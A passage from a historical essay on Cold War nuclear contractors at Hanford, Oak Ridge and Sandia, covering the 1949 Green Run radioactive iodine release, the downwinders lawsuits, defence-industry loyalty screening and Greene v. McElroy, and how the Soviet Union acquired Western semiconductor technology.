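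General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford on 1 September 1946. The court says that General Electric also agreed to earn no profit, while Furman describes both companies' contracts as cost-plus-fixed-fee, under which the government repaid costs and added a sum agreed in advance. DuPont's one-dollar fee fits both descriptions, but it is less clear what General Electric received. General Electric's contract also covered a nuclear installation at Schenectady, New York, where the company had its own research laboratory, so it could gain experience in a new field at the government's expense.

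Neither DuPont nor General Electric had final authority over safety at Hanford. During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation of the workers' camp, but General Leslie Groves, who led the bomb project, refused because a drill would destroy the site's secrecy. General Electric later asked to let the uranium fuel cool for longer before processing it, which would have reduced the radioactive gas released. The Atomic Energy Commission refused because it wanted the plutonium sooner.

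Oak Ridge changed operators more often. DuPont built its research laboratory, the University of Chicago ran it during the war, and Monsanto took over in July 1945. Union Carbide, which already ran a uranium plant nearby, replaced Monsanto in 1948. Some of the work was public, and from 1946 the laboratory shipped radioactive isotopes to hospitals. But Oak Ridge also produced radioactive tantalum, which the Army Chemical Corps scattered in 65 tests of radiological weapons in the Utah desert between 1949 and 1952. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a federal inquiry of the 1990s, found that this programme seems to have stayed formally secret until 1974. Officials repeatedly turned down proposals to announce the tests and often cited fear of public alarm as the reason for secrecy.

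### Truman's request to AT&T

Sandia began in 1945 as a small outpost of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, on a military base outside Albuquerque, where its staff assembled bomb components. After inspecting the weapons sites, David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that the substantial stockpile he had assumed was ready did not exist. The Commission wanted to turn the bomb into a weapon that soldiers could use in the field, which required factory management as well as science. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give up Sandia because its regents thought a university should not make ordnance in peacetime.

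The Commission asked Mervin Kelly of Bell Labs to study the problem. He agreed that Sandia needed industrial management, and on 10 May 1949 Lilienthal and the military recommended AT&T. The evidence suggests that the company had not sought the work, despite Kelly's role. Sandia Lab News (1974), the laboratory's own newspaper, concluded from the documents of the time that the Bell System "was not entirely enthusiastic".

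Lilienthal asked President Truman to show a personal interest and sent him draft letters to choose from. On 13 May, Truman (1949) wrote to Leroy Wilson, the president of AT&T, that the company had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest". Sandia later took its motto from this phrase (Sandia Lab News, 2019). Truman sent a similar letter to Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Labs, who already sat on the Commission's General Advisory Committee and knew the problem well.

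Lilienthal and two colleagues visited Wilson at his home on 30 May. Wilson objected that the Justice Department was suing to break up the combination of research and manufacturing that made AT&T suitable for the task. He feared that the contract would count against AT&T in court, and that people would accuse the company of devising it to influence the suit. On 6 June the Commission's lawyers met two senior Justice Department officials, who saw no antitrust reason to hold the contract back. Wilson then asked for a record that the government had approached AT&T, a statement for stockholders, and a promise that Truman would hear of his concerns. He accepted on 1 July.

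Some writers have suggested that AT&T took on Sandia mainly to gain an advantage in the suit. The best evidence is a memorandum Wilson wrote for his own files, recording that Lilienthal had indicated "in an indirect way" that the Justice Department did not plan to press the case. Furman presents this as one of the assurances that led Wilson to accept, but her note dates the memorandum to 15 August, six weeks after he accepted. Unless Wilson was recording a much earlier conversation, the hint cannot explain his acceptance in July, though it may have made him more comfortable about signing the contract that autumn.

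Wilson's concern about the suit was probably more defensive. Refusing a president's personal request would have been awkward for a company that depended on the government's goodwill, and accepting it without assurances could have given the prosecutors an argument. The Justice Department later refused AT&T's request to postpone the case, although little happened in it until 1951.

### The Sandia contract

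Wilson insisted on taking no profit or fee, partly to avoid the criticism that DuPont had faced. General James McCormack, who directed the Commission's weapons work, wanted to pay a fee so that he could criticise the company's performance and penalise it for blunders. Fred Lack, the Western Electric vice president who negotiated the terms, refused the fee. He also rejected a draft with detailed rules on costs and wanted a contract of about one page. In return for the company working without a fee, he asked for the freedom to run the laboratory according to "good industrial practice", and the final contract adopted that standard.

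Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital, the legal minimum. The new company invested the money in savings bonds. It owned no land, buildings or furniture and paid its bills from a government bank account. In 1979 a United States marshal who came on legal business asked about the corporation's assets, and the treasurer's office showed him a box containing the bond.

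The companies would not proceed without protection against claims. Walter Brown, Western Electric's general counsel, worried that the government's promise to cover claims might extend only to money that Congress had already appropriated, which could be "wholly inadequate for the sort of disaster that is possible". The Commission asked Lindsay Warren, the Comptroller General, who ruled on the legality of federal spending, and he did not object to a broader promise. The government agreed to cover injuries and property damage even if the contractor's negligence had caused them, and the contract's $10 million spending limit did not apply. The government could refuse to repay the company's costs only for wilful misconduct or bad faith by the officers in control.

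The government had the stronger position on patents. Sandia employees had to report every invention to the Commission, which alone decided whether to seek a patent and who would own it. Western Electric also licensed its own patents to the government, free of charge, for use in Sandia's nuclear weapons. AT&T received a non-exclusive licence to use government patents that came out of Sandia, so the government could give competitors the same rights. AT&T also agreed not to profit from selling Sandia any goods or services except communications equipment, a restriction that lasted until October 1983.

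### An open laboratory and a closed one

Sandia Corporation took over the laboratory on 1 November 1949 with a staff of 1,742, only 14 of whom had come from the Bell System. That number rose to about 70 by April 1953, and in 1987 it was 13 out of 8,200. The contract let Sandia borrow managers, engineers, accountants and purchasing experts from anywhere in the Bell System for as long as it needed them, and most of the people it borrowed held senior posts. By 1988, seven of Sandia's presidents had come from Bell and two from Western Electric.

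Bell also supplied its working methods. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* says that the government modelled the laboratory on Bell Labs, where engineers designed things that a factory could make. The contract later replaced "good industrial practice" with the practices of Western Electric. Kelly flew to Albuquerque in July 1949 with the party that planned the takeover, and he also spoke at the first transistor symposium in September 1951.

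Weapon designs could not move in the other direction. Sandia's staff had to follow the Commission's security regulations, preserve every drawing, notebook and letter, and hand them over on request. AT&T could not choose to publish a Sandia result, as it had the transistor, because the information was Restricted Data and the records were at the Commission's disposal.

Military work was easier to isolate at Sandia than at Murray Hill, where army and telephone projects were hard to separate. Sandia did only government work and was about 2,000 miles from the telephone company's research. But engineers who came back to Bell Labs kept whatever they had learned about testing or reliability, even if they could not discuss weapons. Furman counts the people Bell lent to Sandia but does not trace what they did after they returned, so it is hard to judge how much this benefited the company.

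### The release of radioactive iodine at Hanford

Secrecy at these sites covered dangers to people living nearby as well as weapon designs. The best-documented case happened at Hanford while General Electric ran the site, a month after AT&T took over Sandia.

Hanford's reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium. Chemists dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and a radioactive gas, iodine-131, escaped through a tall chimney. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to wait before dissolving the fuel. By 1949 Hanford usually waited 90 to 100 days, and devices called scrubbers removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine that remained.

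After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium factories by detecting the gases they gave off. Hanford had become so much cleaner that Air Force aircraft could detect its emissions from no more than two miles away. On 25 October, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed to release enough radioactive gas for a proper test. They called it the Green Run because the fuel was "green", meaning it had been cooled only briefly.

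In the early hours of 3 December, the plant dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. Sixteen days is two half-lives of the radioactive iodine, so a quarter of it was left, roughly 600 times as much as would have remained after the usual 90 days. About 8,000 curies went up the chimney. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays a second.) ACHRE thought this was almost certainly Hanford's largest release in a single day, although it was little more than 1 per cent of the nearly 685,000 curies that the plant had released from 1944 to 1947.

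According to the National Park Service, General Electric's health division had set five weather conditions for the test to keep the gas aloft, where aircraft could follow it. The weather did not turn out as planned, but Healy, by then a General Electric employee, decided on the evening of 2 December to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The cloud hung over the area for several days, and much more iodine reached the ground than expected. Some plants had 400 times the iodine level then thought safe for livestock to eat over the long term.

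Herbert Parker, who ran the site's radiation safety, called the risk to staff "negligible" but wrote that his divisions would resist a repeat. Neither he nor Healy knew that children would receive the largest doses, from the milk of cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Healy said decades later that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known.

The test seems to have been of little use. Aircraft detected the gas more than 100 miles away, but the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence do not mention the test. A 1952 Commission report on detecting plutonium factories relied instead on routine surveys of Hanford, and cited the release only in a list of times staff had used one kind of instrument.

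### What the neighbours did not know

The government first disclosed the release in 1986, in historical documents that citizens' groups had requested. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, reports that the Energy Department published most of the technical report in 1989 and the Air Force declassified more of it in 1991. Senator John Glenn then asked the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, about such releases, and its *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) describes the Hanford test and several others.

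ACHRE accepted that the government had a good reason to hide the purpose of the test, because the Soviet Union could have used that information to conceal its own plants. But this did not settle whether the government also had to hide the danger. With a warning, people could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate. Hanford also misled farmers in 1946, when Karl Herde, a biologist employed by DuPont, visited farms with two security agents who introduced him as an expert from the Department of Agriculture. He told the farmers he was testing an instrument that measured their animals' health, but he was measuring radioactive iodine in the animals' thyroid glands.

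In 1954 Parker warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish for many years, partly because of the likely public reaction and partly because the figures might have allowed an enemy to estimate how much plutonium the site was making. Plutonium output was a military secret, which made it easy to conceal the embarrassing contamination as well.

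### The companies' defence

Thousands of people sued after a government study in 1990 disclosed the scale of the emissions. Their claims mostly concerned the iodine released in routine production, which was much more than the December 1949 test released. The companies mainly argued that they had done what the government asked, within limits it had approved, and for patriotic reasons.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the companies' defense. Contractors who follow federal specifications can share the government's immunity from suit, but the Supreme Court had clearly established that rule only in 1988, weeks before Congress revised the law on nuclear accidents. The judges thought immunity would defeat that law's purpose of compensating victims. They treated the wartime limits on exposure as internal rules without legal force. They considered it a close question whether the companies qualified for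 the exemption that protects firms carrying out a public duty, but ruled that they did not because they had no legal obligation to run Hanford.

General Electric's strongest defence was that it had asked for longer cooling times and the Commission had refused. This defence is much weaker for the December release, because the company's representatives agreed to the plan and one of its employees gave the order to proceed in poor weather.

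The companies did better on whether the iodine had made the plaintiffs ill. Studies had linked thyroid disease to doses of 100 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) or more, and some suggested an effect at 40. None of the six plaintiffs whose cases went to trial in 2005 had received more than 100. The jury awarded $227,508 and $317,251 to two plaintiffs with thyroid cancer, found against three others and could not agree on the sixth, who lost a second trial. Fox News reported that Kevin Van Wart, a lawyer for the companies, then said the result showed that claims of harm from small doses were unfounded. The appeals court later overturned three of the verdicts in the companies' favor because of errors in what evidence was allowed at trial.

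The companies were the defendants in the Hanford downwinders case, but the Department of Energy had a contractual right to direct their defence and had to repay both its costs and any damages, according to the department's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* (2008). The defence cost more than $60 million, according to The Spokesman-Review. Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford Downwinders Case Ends After Decades in Court* (2015) reported that the last of about 3,000 claimants settled or gave up in October 2015. The settlements were confidential.

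### Why AT&T left Sandia

AT&T announced in May 1992 that it would stop running Sandia when its contract expired in September 1993. According to Physics Today, the company said that the Cold War was over and it was time to leave nuclear weapons work and concentrate on telecommunications. By then AT&T had lost its telephone monopoly in the break-up of 1984 and was giving more weight to profit and foreign markets than to public service and basic research.

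AT&T also had another reason, liability, which it did not emphasise. After serious pollution at weapons plants such as Rocky Flats in Colorado, the Energy Department was pressing contractors to accept more liability for accidents and contamination. C. Paul Robinson, a vice president at Sandia, confirmed to the Los Angeles Times that this was one of AT&T's concerns. An AT&T spokesman would say only that the company and Sandia were both changing. Robinson's account is believable because AT&T had agreed to work without a fee in 1949 on the understanding that the government would bear the risk.

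Martin Marietta, a defence company that was already running Oak Ridge, won the contract to run Sandia. Its fee for the first year was $10.3 million, less than 1 per cent of Sandia's annual budget of $1.3 billion. Martin Marietta took over Sandia Corporation, and Albert Narath stayed on as director. When the Energy Department later considered cutting the fees of laboratory operators, industry officials told Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor that the department would also have to reduce the operators' risk.

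## Clearances and loyalty screening in defence firms, 1947 to 1960

The companies that ran Hanford and Sandia, like firms that took classified contracts in their own plants, could give secret work only to people the government had approved. During the Second World War the army could have a worker removed from a defence plant without giving a reason or revealing its evidence. In March 1946 it began to require secrecy agreements, under which a contractor needed written consent before letting an employee see Secret or Top Secret information. Over the next few years the armed services expanded this requirement into a system of questionnaires, investigations and boards, aimed mainly at Communists. Failing the screening was not an offence, and an engineer who failed could still do unclassified work, but there were few such jobs in fields such as aeronautics.

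### How a firm and its engineers obtained clearance

A firm first needed a facility clearance for the site where it would do the secret work. Young (1965), in *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs*, found that after the war each service cleared sites for itself, so one plant might need three clearances, and one service could reject a plant another had accepted. In mid-1953 the Defense Department put each plant under a single service, whatever contracts the plant held.

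The government granted a site a facility clearance only if the firm's key managers held personal clearances at least as high. A firm therefore had a strong reason to part with an executive whom officials distrusted, even if it trusted him.

An engineer who needed access to secrets filled in a questionnaire. The version Young describes, from the early 1960s, asked about citizenship, earlier clearances and membership of organisations that the Attorney General had listed as subversive. It also asked whether the applicant had lived in a Communist country or had relatives there. The amount of checking depended on how highly the information was classified and on the applicant's nationality.

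| Clearance, early 1960s | Who granted it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential, US citizen | Usually the firm | The questionnaire and the firm's own employment records |
| Secret, US citizen | The government | A search of federal agencies' files |
| Top Secret, US citizen | The government | An investigation of up to 15 years of the person's life |
| Any grade, immigrant who had declared an intention to become a citizen | The government | The same full investigation |

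The Yale law professor Ralph Brown (1955), in *The Operation of Personnel Security Programs*, wrote mainly about government employees but said that the basic pattern of checks was the same for contractors. Officials began with a name check, searching the files of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), military intelligence, the House Committee on Un-American Activities and others for anything unfavourable, including suspect friends and reported opinions. If they found something, investigators usually interviewed the person's friends, neighbours, colleagues and even grocer.

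Brown saw several ways the resulting report could mislead. Investigators took few notes, and some people they interviewed later complained of misrepresentation. Editors then condensed the raw files and tended to stress unfavourable material because the purpose was to find risks. The FBI also hid the identities of many sources, some of them undercover agents and others casual informants who did not want anyone to know what they had said. Officials who read the report had to rely on the FBI's ratings of its informants' reliability.

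### The boards

The services changed their boards several times, but the system always had one body to make the first decision and another to hear the employee's objections.

| Period | First decision | Hearing or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 to March 1953 | Army-Navy-Air Force Personnel Security Board | Industrial Employment Review Board |
| May 1953 to early 1955 | Screening division of a regional board in New York, Chicago or San Francisco | Appeal division of the same regional board |
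| 1955 to 1960 | Central Screening Board in Washington | Hearing board in one of the three cities, then in some cases a Central Review Board |

The test for clearance also changed, so that an unresolved doubt counted against the employee. Under criteria issued in November 1949, a board refused clearance if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the person's conduct or associations fell into one of six listed categories. From May 1953, it granted clearance only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of national security", and it had 22 criteria to consider.

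Under the 1955 rules, a service that wanted to refuse someone a clearance sent the case to the Central Screening Board. If the board agreed, it prepared a Statement of Reasons. The programme's director suspended any existing clearance when he sent out the statement, so an engineer could lose access to his work before anyone had heard his side. If he did not answer within ten days, he lost the clearance automatically. If he answered, he could ask for a hearing and bring a lawyer, but he usually could not question the people who had informed on him, which the hearing board was supposed to take into account.

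It is doubtful how well screening boards could judge the reliability of the evidence they received. In November 1955 Jerome Fenton, who directed the Defense Department's industrial screening, admitted to a Senate subcommittee that investigators' reports could contain second-, third- or fourth-hand hearsay. A security adviser helped each board to "separate the wheat from the chaff", but the adviser had not interviewed the witnesses.

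When the government withdrew an employee's clearance, the employer usually decided what happened to the job. The Defense Department's manual for contractors said that excluding someone from classified work did "not imply the dismissal" of that person. Brown wrote that the employer might find him other work or fire him. The department told the firm only the outcome of the case, unless the employee asked in writing for the firm to receive the Statement of Reasons. Managers might therefore know that the government distrusted an engineer without knowing why. The department repaid lost wages to people whom it suspended and later cleared, and Congress voted money for this in the mid-1950s.

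Unions could challenge a dismissal before a labour arbitrator. By 1955 the National Academy of Arbitrators was distinguishing disputes over job losses that followed a refused clearance from disputes in which the employer itself had judged a worker a security risk.

### The numbers screened and refused

The usual estimate is that the industrial programme covered about three million people. The Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) gives this figure, citing Brown's *Loyalty and Security* (1958) and a 1956 report by the New York City Bar Association. But Brown's 1955 article gave three million as the combined total for three programmes, covering Defense Department contractors, Atomic Energy Commission contractors, and sailors and waterfront workers, so the Defense Department's share was probably somewhat smaller.

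The number of refusals is much less certain. The Secretary of the Army's report for 1949 gave the number of cases and appeals, and in 1956 the Defense Department issued the first annual report on its *Industrial personnel security review program*. Even a complete count of formal refusals would understate the effect. Brown (1986) wrote in *Loyalty-Security Programs* that unfavourable information usually ended an applicant's chances of a job, while an existing employee could get formal charges and a hearing. The count would also leave out engineers who resigned or whom a firm never put forward for clearance.

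### Greene v. McElroy

William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), a Maryland defence manufacturer, as a junior engineer in 1937 and rose to vice president and general manager. The navy used a rocket launcher he had designed and a flight simulator whose development he had sped up. The army and air force gave him three clearances in 1949 and 1950, two of them Top Secret.

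In November 1951 the Personnel Security Board told ERCO that doubts about Greene had put the company's own clearances in jeopardy, and in December it revoked Greene's clearance. He appealed and won back his access to Secret work after a hearing in January 1952. In March 1953 the Secretary of Defense abolished both the Personnel Security Board and the board that had heard the appeal. On 17 April, before their replacements existed and without a new hearing, Navy Secretary Robert Anderson wrote to ERCO and asked it to bar Greene from navy projects. ERCO's president called the loss "a serious blow to company operations" and asked to discuss it. The navy replied that discussion would "serve no useful purpose". ERCO discharged Greene on 23 April because it had no work that an executive in his position could do without a clearance.

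The charges concerned the years 1942 to 1947, when Greene was married to a woman whom the government described as an ardent Communist. They included:

- belonging to a bookshop association that the Attorney General had listed as Communist
- keeping Communist publications at home
- investing about $1,000 in a radio station with supposedly pro-Communist shareholders
- attending a 1947 dinner of the Southern Conference for Human Welfare, which several Supreme Court justices had also attended
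- meeting Soviet embassy officials
- associating with Nathan Silvermaster, whom the government had identified as a Soviet spy

Greene said that he had rejected his wife's politics and that the suspect friends were hers. Silvermaster had been her superior at the Department of Agriculture. Greene said he had visited the embassy to sell ERCO's products, and the company's senior executives, whose own clearances nobody questioned, confirmed this. The government called no witnesses at his 1952 hearing. At the hearing in April 1954, the board again relied on reports that it would not show him, and its members questioned him on statements by informants whom they would not name. They asked his witnesses whether there were beds without mattresses in the house and whether his wife received dinner guests in overalls.

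The board ruled against Greene, and a review board upheld the decision in March 1956. He had earned $18,000 a year at ERCO. He could not find a job in aeronautics and became a draftsman for an architectural firm at $4,400 a year.

Greene sued, arguing that the government had taken his livelihood without due process of law. The lower courts rejected his case, but on 29 June 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, eight to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures a person and depends on disputed facts, the government must normally reveal its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. Cross-examination might have exposed poor memory or malice in Greene's accusers.

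The ruling was narrower than this reasoning. The Court held that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away a person's job without allowing cross-examination. The government relied partly on Truman's and Eisenhower's classification orders, but these dealt with who could receive secrets, and Warren found nothing in them about hearings. He also refused to treat the money for lost wages as proof that Congress had approved the procedures. The Court did not decide whether such hearings were unconstitutional, or whether the President alone could authorise them.

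Justice Tom Clark, who as Attorney General in 1947 had advised that nuclear secrecy might cover private research, was the lone dissenter. He argued that nobody had a constitutional right to see military secrets, and that the government had given Greene access for its own benefit and could withdraw it, as ERCO's contract allowed. He also pointed out that officials had reported on the programme to successive presidents and that the Senate had printed the programme's rules in 1955. His argument on access is strong, but it does not answer Warren's objection to the way officials had decided that Greene was untrustworthy. Clark also claimed that the Court had ordered cabinet members to restore Greene's access to secrets. Justice John Harlan, who voted with the majority, wrote that nothing in the Court's opinion required this.

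Clark predicted that Greene would claim his lost wages. Greene did, and the Supreme Court ruled for him again in *Greene v. United States* (1964).

### Executive Order 10865

Clark had also noted that the President could fix the defect by authorising the programme in an executive order. Eisenhower did this on 20 February 1960 with *Executive Order 10865*, which still governs contractors' clearances, including those of AI companies' staff. Before refusing or revoking a clearance, a department had to give written reasons, allow time for a sworn reply, and offer a hearing at which the person could have a lawyer. It also had to say which allegations it had upheld. Young observed that the earlier rules already contained most of this, and that the important change was a right to cross-examine hostile witnesses.

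That right had two main exceptions. A department could use a statement from a confidential informant who gathered intelligence for the government if the head of the agency that supplied it certified that naming him would seriously harm the national interest. It could also use a reliable and important statement from someone who could not testify because of death, illness or another cause that the department's head considered sufficient. In either case the employee received a summary of the statement, and only the department's head could rule against him, after personally reviewing the case.

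A separate clause let a department head bypass the whole procedure if he decided that following it was incompatible with national security. The Workers Defense League, a labour rights group, complained that this power made the official both prosecutor and judge, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower's New Security Order for Defense Workers*.

Brown wrote in 1986 that the Greene decision had little effect. His example was the law on dismissing government employees, which still did not require that they be told who had accused them. His judgement seems too harsh for contractors' staff, who gained a right they had not had before. But Brown was right that the Court had avoided the constitutional question. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the navy to bar a cook, Rachel Brawner, from a government gun factory without a hearing, and distinguished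 her case from that of an engineer working for a private contractor on private property.

### General Electric and the Fifth Amendment

Government screening concerned access to secrets. In December 1953 General Electric, which was still running Hanford, adopted its own loyalty rule. It covered admitted Communists and employees who invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination when questioned about Communist links in an official inquiry.

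General Electric suspended the employees concerned and discharged them if they did not clear themselves. TIME's *Management* reported that Lemuel Boulware, a vice president, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suspended 17 people with pay and given them 90 days to answer the questions or get a clean bill of health from the government. The company therefore still relied on the government's judgement but applied the penalty itself. The Constitution limited what Congress and the Defense Department could do to these employees but did not stop a private employer from dismissing them.

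The United Electrical Workers, a union that General Electric had long accused of Communist leadership, sued over the discharge of a member named Nelson, arguing that the company's rule against uncooperative witnesses broke their collective bargaining contract. A federal district judge issued an opinion on 30 December 1954 (Leagle, 1954), and an appeals court took up the case in 1956. The dispute was partly about union power, since the rule also helped the company remove union activists.

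*GE*, a profile in the magazine *Dissent*, described General Electric as the first private employer with a "loyalty" programme. That is true only if blacklists do not count, because film and broadcasting companies were already refusing to employ people with suspected Communist ties.

### Fort Monmouth

In the autumn of 1953 Senator Joseph McCarthy began investigating alleged espionage at the Fort Monmouth laboratories of the Army Signal Corps, which administered Bell Labs' transistor contract. Julius Rosenberg, executed that June for conspiring to give atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, had been a Signal Corps inspector during the Second World War. McCarthy claimed that Rosenberg's spy ring might still be active.

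The inquiry extended to the Signal Corps' private contractors. McCarthy's subcommittee questioned employees of the Federal Telecommunications Laboratories in Nutley, New Jersey, a research arm of the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation. Even if a witness had a valid clearance, the company could not easily ignore such questioning, because the publicity threatened the company's standing with its military customer.

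McCarthy had little opposition on his own subcommittee. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, its Democratic members were absent from 10 July 1953 to 25 January 1954. They had walked out over his control of the staff. The army suspended several dozen civilian employees at Fort Monmouth, many of them engineers and scientists. No espionage prosecutions followed, and the army eventually reinstated most of them, some only after years of hearings and lawsuits. The army's conflict with McCarthy led to the televised hearings of 1954 that ruined his reputation.

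### The effect on research

The screening excluded people for political associations that were often old or indirect, and it placed heavier demands on foreign-born scientists. Rules in the early 1960s barred foreigners from clearance unless they had formally declared that they intended to become citizens. Immigrants who had done so needed a full investigation even for access to Confidential material, whereas a firm could clear citizens for it on its own authority. Naturalised citizens had the same standing as other citizens, but anyone with relatives in the Soviet bloc became a "Hostage Case", which government officials had to review.

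The rules of the 1950s may have differed in detail, but foreign scientists clearly had difficulty then too. They needed specific clearance even to attend Bell Labs' 1951 transistor symposium. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Processing of Aliens for AEC Clearance Under the Access Permit Program* (1956) shows that officials were still considering how to clear foreigners who worked for companies with access to nuclear data. A foreign physicist could do unclassified research in a company laboratory but could not easily join colleagues on a military contract.

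Direct evidence of lost research consists mostly of individual cases. Greene's is one of the clearest, since he was a successful designer of naval equipment who then spent years drawing buildings. But ERCO wrote its letter about his value to persuade the navy to take him back, and the court record does not identify a project that failed without him. Large companies could still plan to expand their research. Physics Today's *G‐E and Science* (1953) reported that General Electric intended to increase its fundamental research staff from 1,000 to 1,500, months before the company adopted its loyalty rule.

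Delay probably affected more people than refusal did. By mid-1954 the regional boards had a backlog of cases, and the Defense Department allowed interim clearances when waiting would harm its work. Some checks were also unnecessary. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission reported processing 3,750 fewer requests for its Q clearance, which gave access to Restricted Data, than in the previous year. Hiring and the size of the workforce had not fallen, but the Commission had begun screening out needless requests.

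Critics and defenders drew different lessons from these problems. In 1956 the New York City Bar Association's committee recommended limiting clearance to sensitive positions, and the Federation of American Scientists supported its report. A year later a federal commission proposed a central security office and more efficient protection of industrial and atomic plants, according to Walz's *Security Report Urges Revamping of U.S. Program* (1957).

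Defenders of screening could point to real spies. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, engineers in Rosenberg's circle, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on military electronics for private firms. Soviet cables that the American government released in the 1990s also support the charge against Silvermaster, though knowing him did not make Greene a spy. Barr and Sarant did much of their spying during the war, before the services set up the boards and procedures of the 1950s, so their case is better evidence of the danger than of how well the later system worked.

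U.S. News & World Report's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* cited Joseph Petersen, whom investigators caught in a recheck of federal employees that Eisenhower had ordered. Petersen received a seven-year sentence for misusing secret information about communications intelligence. He worked for the National Security Agency, not a contractor, and had given documents to the Dutch, who were American allies, so a search for Communist sympathies alone would have been a poor way to find him. His case supports careful investigation, but it has little bearing on whether an engineer should be able to question his accusers, because Petersen pleaded guilty.

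## How the Soviet Union acquired Western semiconductor technology, 1948 to 1985

The armed services screened engineers to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, but Bell Labs published the physics of the transistor in journals that Soviet engineers could read. Over the next four decades the Soviet Union also employed two American engineers, bought Western equipment openly, and smuggled or stole what it could not buy. Bell Labs' openness harmed the United States if Soviet engineers learned mainly from the published papers; otherwise, secrecy about the physics would have achieved little.

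### Papers and the first Soviet transistors

Soviet engineers made a transistor within a year of the Bell Labs announcement. According to later Russian accounts, Aleksandr Krasilov, a specialist in crystal detectors for radar, and Susanna Madoyan, a student working under him, built a point-contact device at an institute near Moscow early in 1949. It worked for about an hour at most before someone had to readjust the contacts. According to *First transistors USSR*, a page on the collector's website Vintage Technics, Soviet engineers had a set of experimental types in 1953, and factories made the first standard ones from 1954. Western Electric had begun producing transistors in 1951.

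Soviet publishers also translated American books. Shockley's textbook *Electrons and Holes in Semiconductors*, published in 1950, appeared in Russian in 1953. Bell's manufacturing manual, *Transistor Technology*, went on public sale only in 1958, four years after Soviet factories started making transistors. However, a copy of the 1952 edition for licensees may have reached Moscow earlier.

Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, found that Western influence on Soviet computing in the early 1950s came mostly through technical literature, with little trade in products and hardly any joint work. Soviet engineers could do a great deal with that literature, and their first stored-program computer ran in 1951, two years after the first British one.

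The Soviets were much slower to use transistors in computers. The M-20, which the Soviet military used, still ran on vacuum tubes when production began in about 1958, and a transistorised version, the M-220, appeared only in late 1964. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of one transistorised series between 1960 and 1963.

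Goodman argued that the Soviet military could have had better transistorised computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them, and that it had chosen other priorities rather than lacked information. The government also restricted its citizens' travel, so Soviet specialists had few chances to learn directly from Western engineers, which Goodman considered a very effective way to pass on technology.

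### Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant

Barr and Sarant, engineers who had spied with Julius Rosenberg, later moved to the Soviet Union. Usdin's book on the two men, which includes the chapter *Zelenograd, the Soviet Silicon Valley, 1962–1965*, follows them from the army's laboratories at Fort Monmouth to Western Electric, which it covers from 1942 to 1945. Barr then joined Sperry Gyroscope, a defence contractor. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Joel Barr, aka Iosif Veniaminovich Berg*, Sperry dismissed him when it learned that he was a Communist.

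Barr moved to Paris and then Prague, where he called himself Joseph Berg and claimed to come from Johannesburg. Sarant fled the United States in 1950, after Rosenberg's arrest, joined Barr in Prague, and took the name Philip Staros. In 1956 the two men moved to the Soviet Union and set up a laboratory in Leningrad. Usdin (2005) judged in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* that the American government's most important failure in these cases was "one of imagination".

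They could not have taken Bell's transistor know-how with them, because they left Western Electric about two years before the transistor existed, and both had left the United States before the company began making transistors in 1951. They did bring experience of American radar design and manufacturing, and they could read the Western literature easily.

Historians disagree about how much Staros and Berg achieved. Computer History Museum's *The Origins of Zelenograd*, the announcement of a talk by Usdin, credits them with managing the creation of the Soviet microelectronics industry. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, visited their laboratory in 1962, and later that year the government approved a new microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow. Russian historians of the industry, such as Boris Malashevich, give more of the credit to Aleksandr Shokin, the official in charge of electronics.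 Physics Today's *The American Connection to Soviet Microelectronics* described Staros and Berg as "competent, but not particularly outstanding" engineers, although it also called Staros's Leningrad bureau the Soviet centre for microelectronics and minicomputers in the 1960s.

Lashevsky, Havkin and Lavrentyev, who knew both Barr and Sarant, describe one of the pair's lasting products in *Integral Memory Cubes* (2014). Barr and Sarant's team developed a compact computer memory that resisted radiation so well that, as far as one of the three writers knew, a factory was still making it for spare parts in 2010. But it stored data in ferrite, a magnetic material, and so did not depend on semiconductor technology. The evidence suggests that Barr and Sarant were energetic organisers who helped persuade Soviet leaders to invest in microelectronics, but it does not show that they delivered the means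 of making it. Their case was also rare, as *Physics Today* found virtually no other Western engineers who had moved to the Soviet Union to do military research.

### Line X and the Farewell documents

In 1970 the Soviet government set up Directorate T, a KGB unit that collected foreign science and technology through a network of officers called Line X. According to Gus Weiss in *The Farewell Dossier*, Soviet leaders had recognised that they were strong in pure science but lacked the production know-how to compete with the United States. Weiss saw much of this first-hand while working on technology policy at the White House under several presidents.

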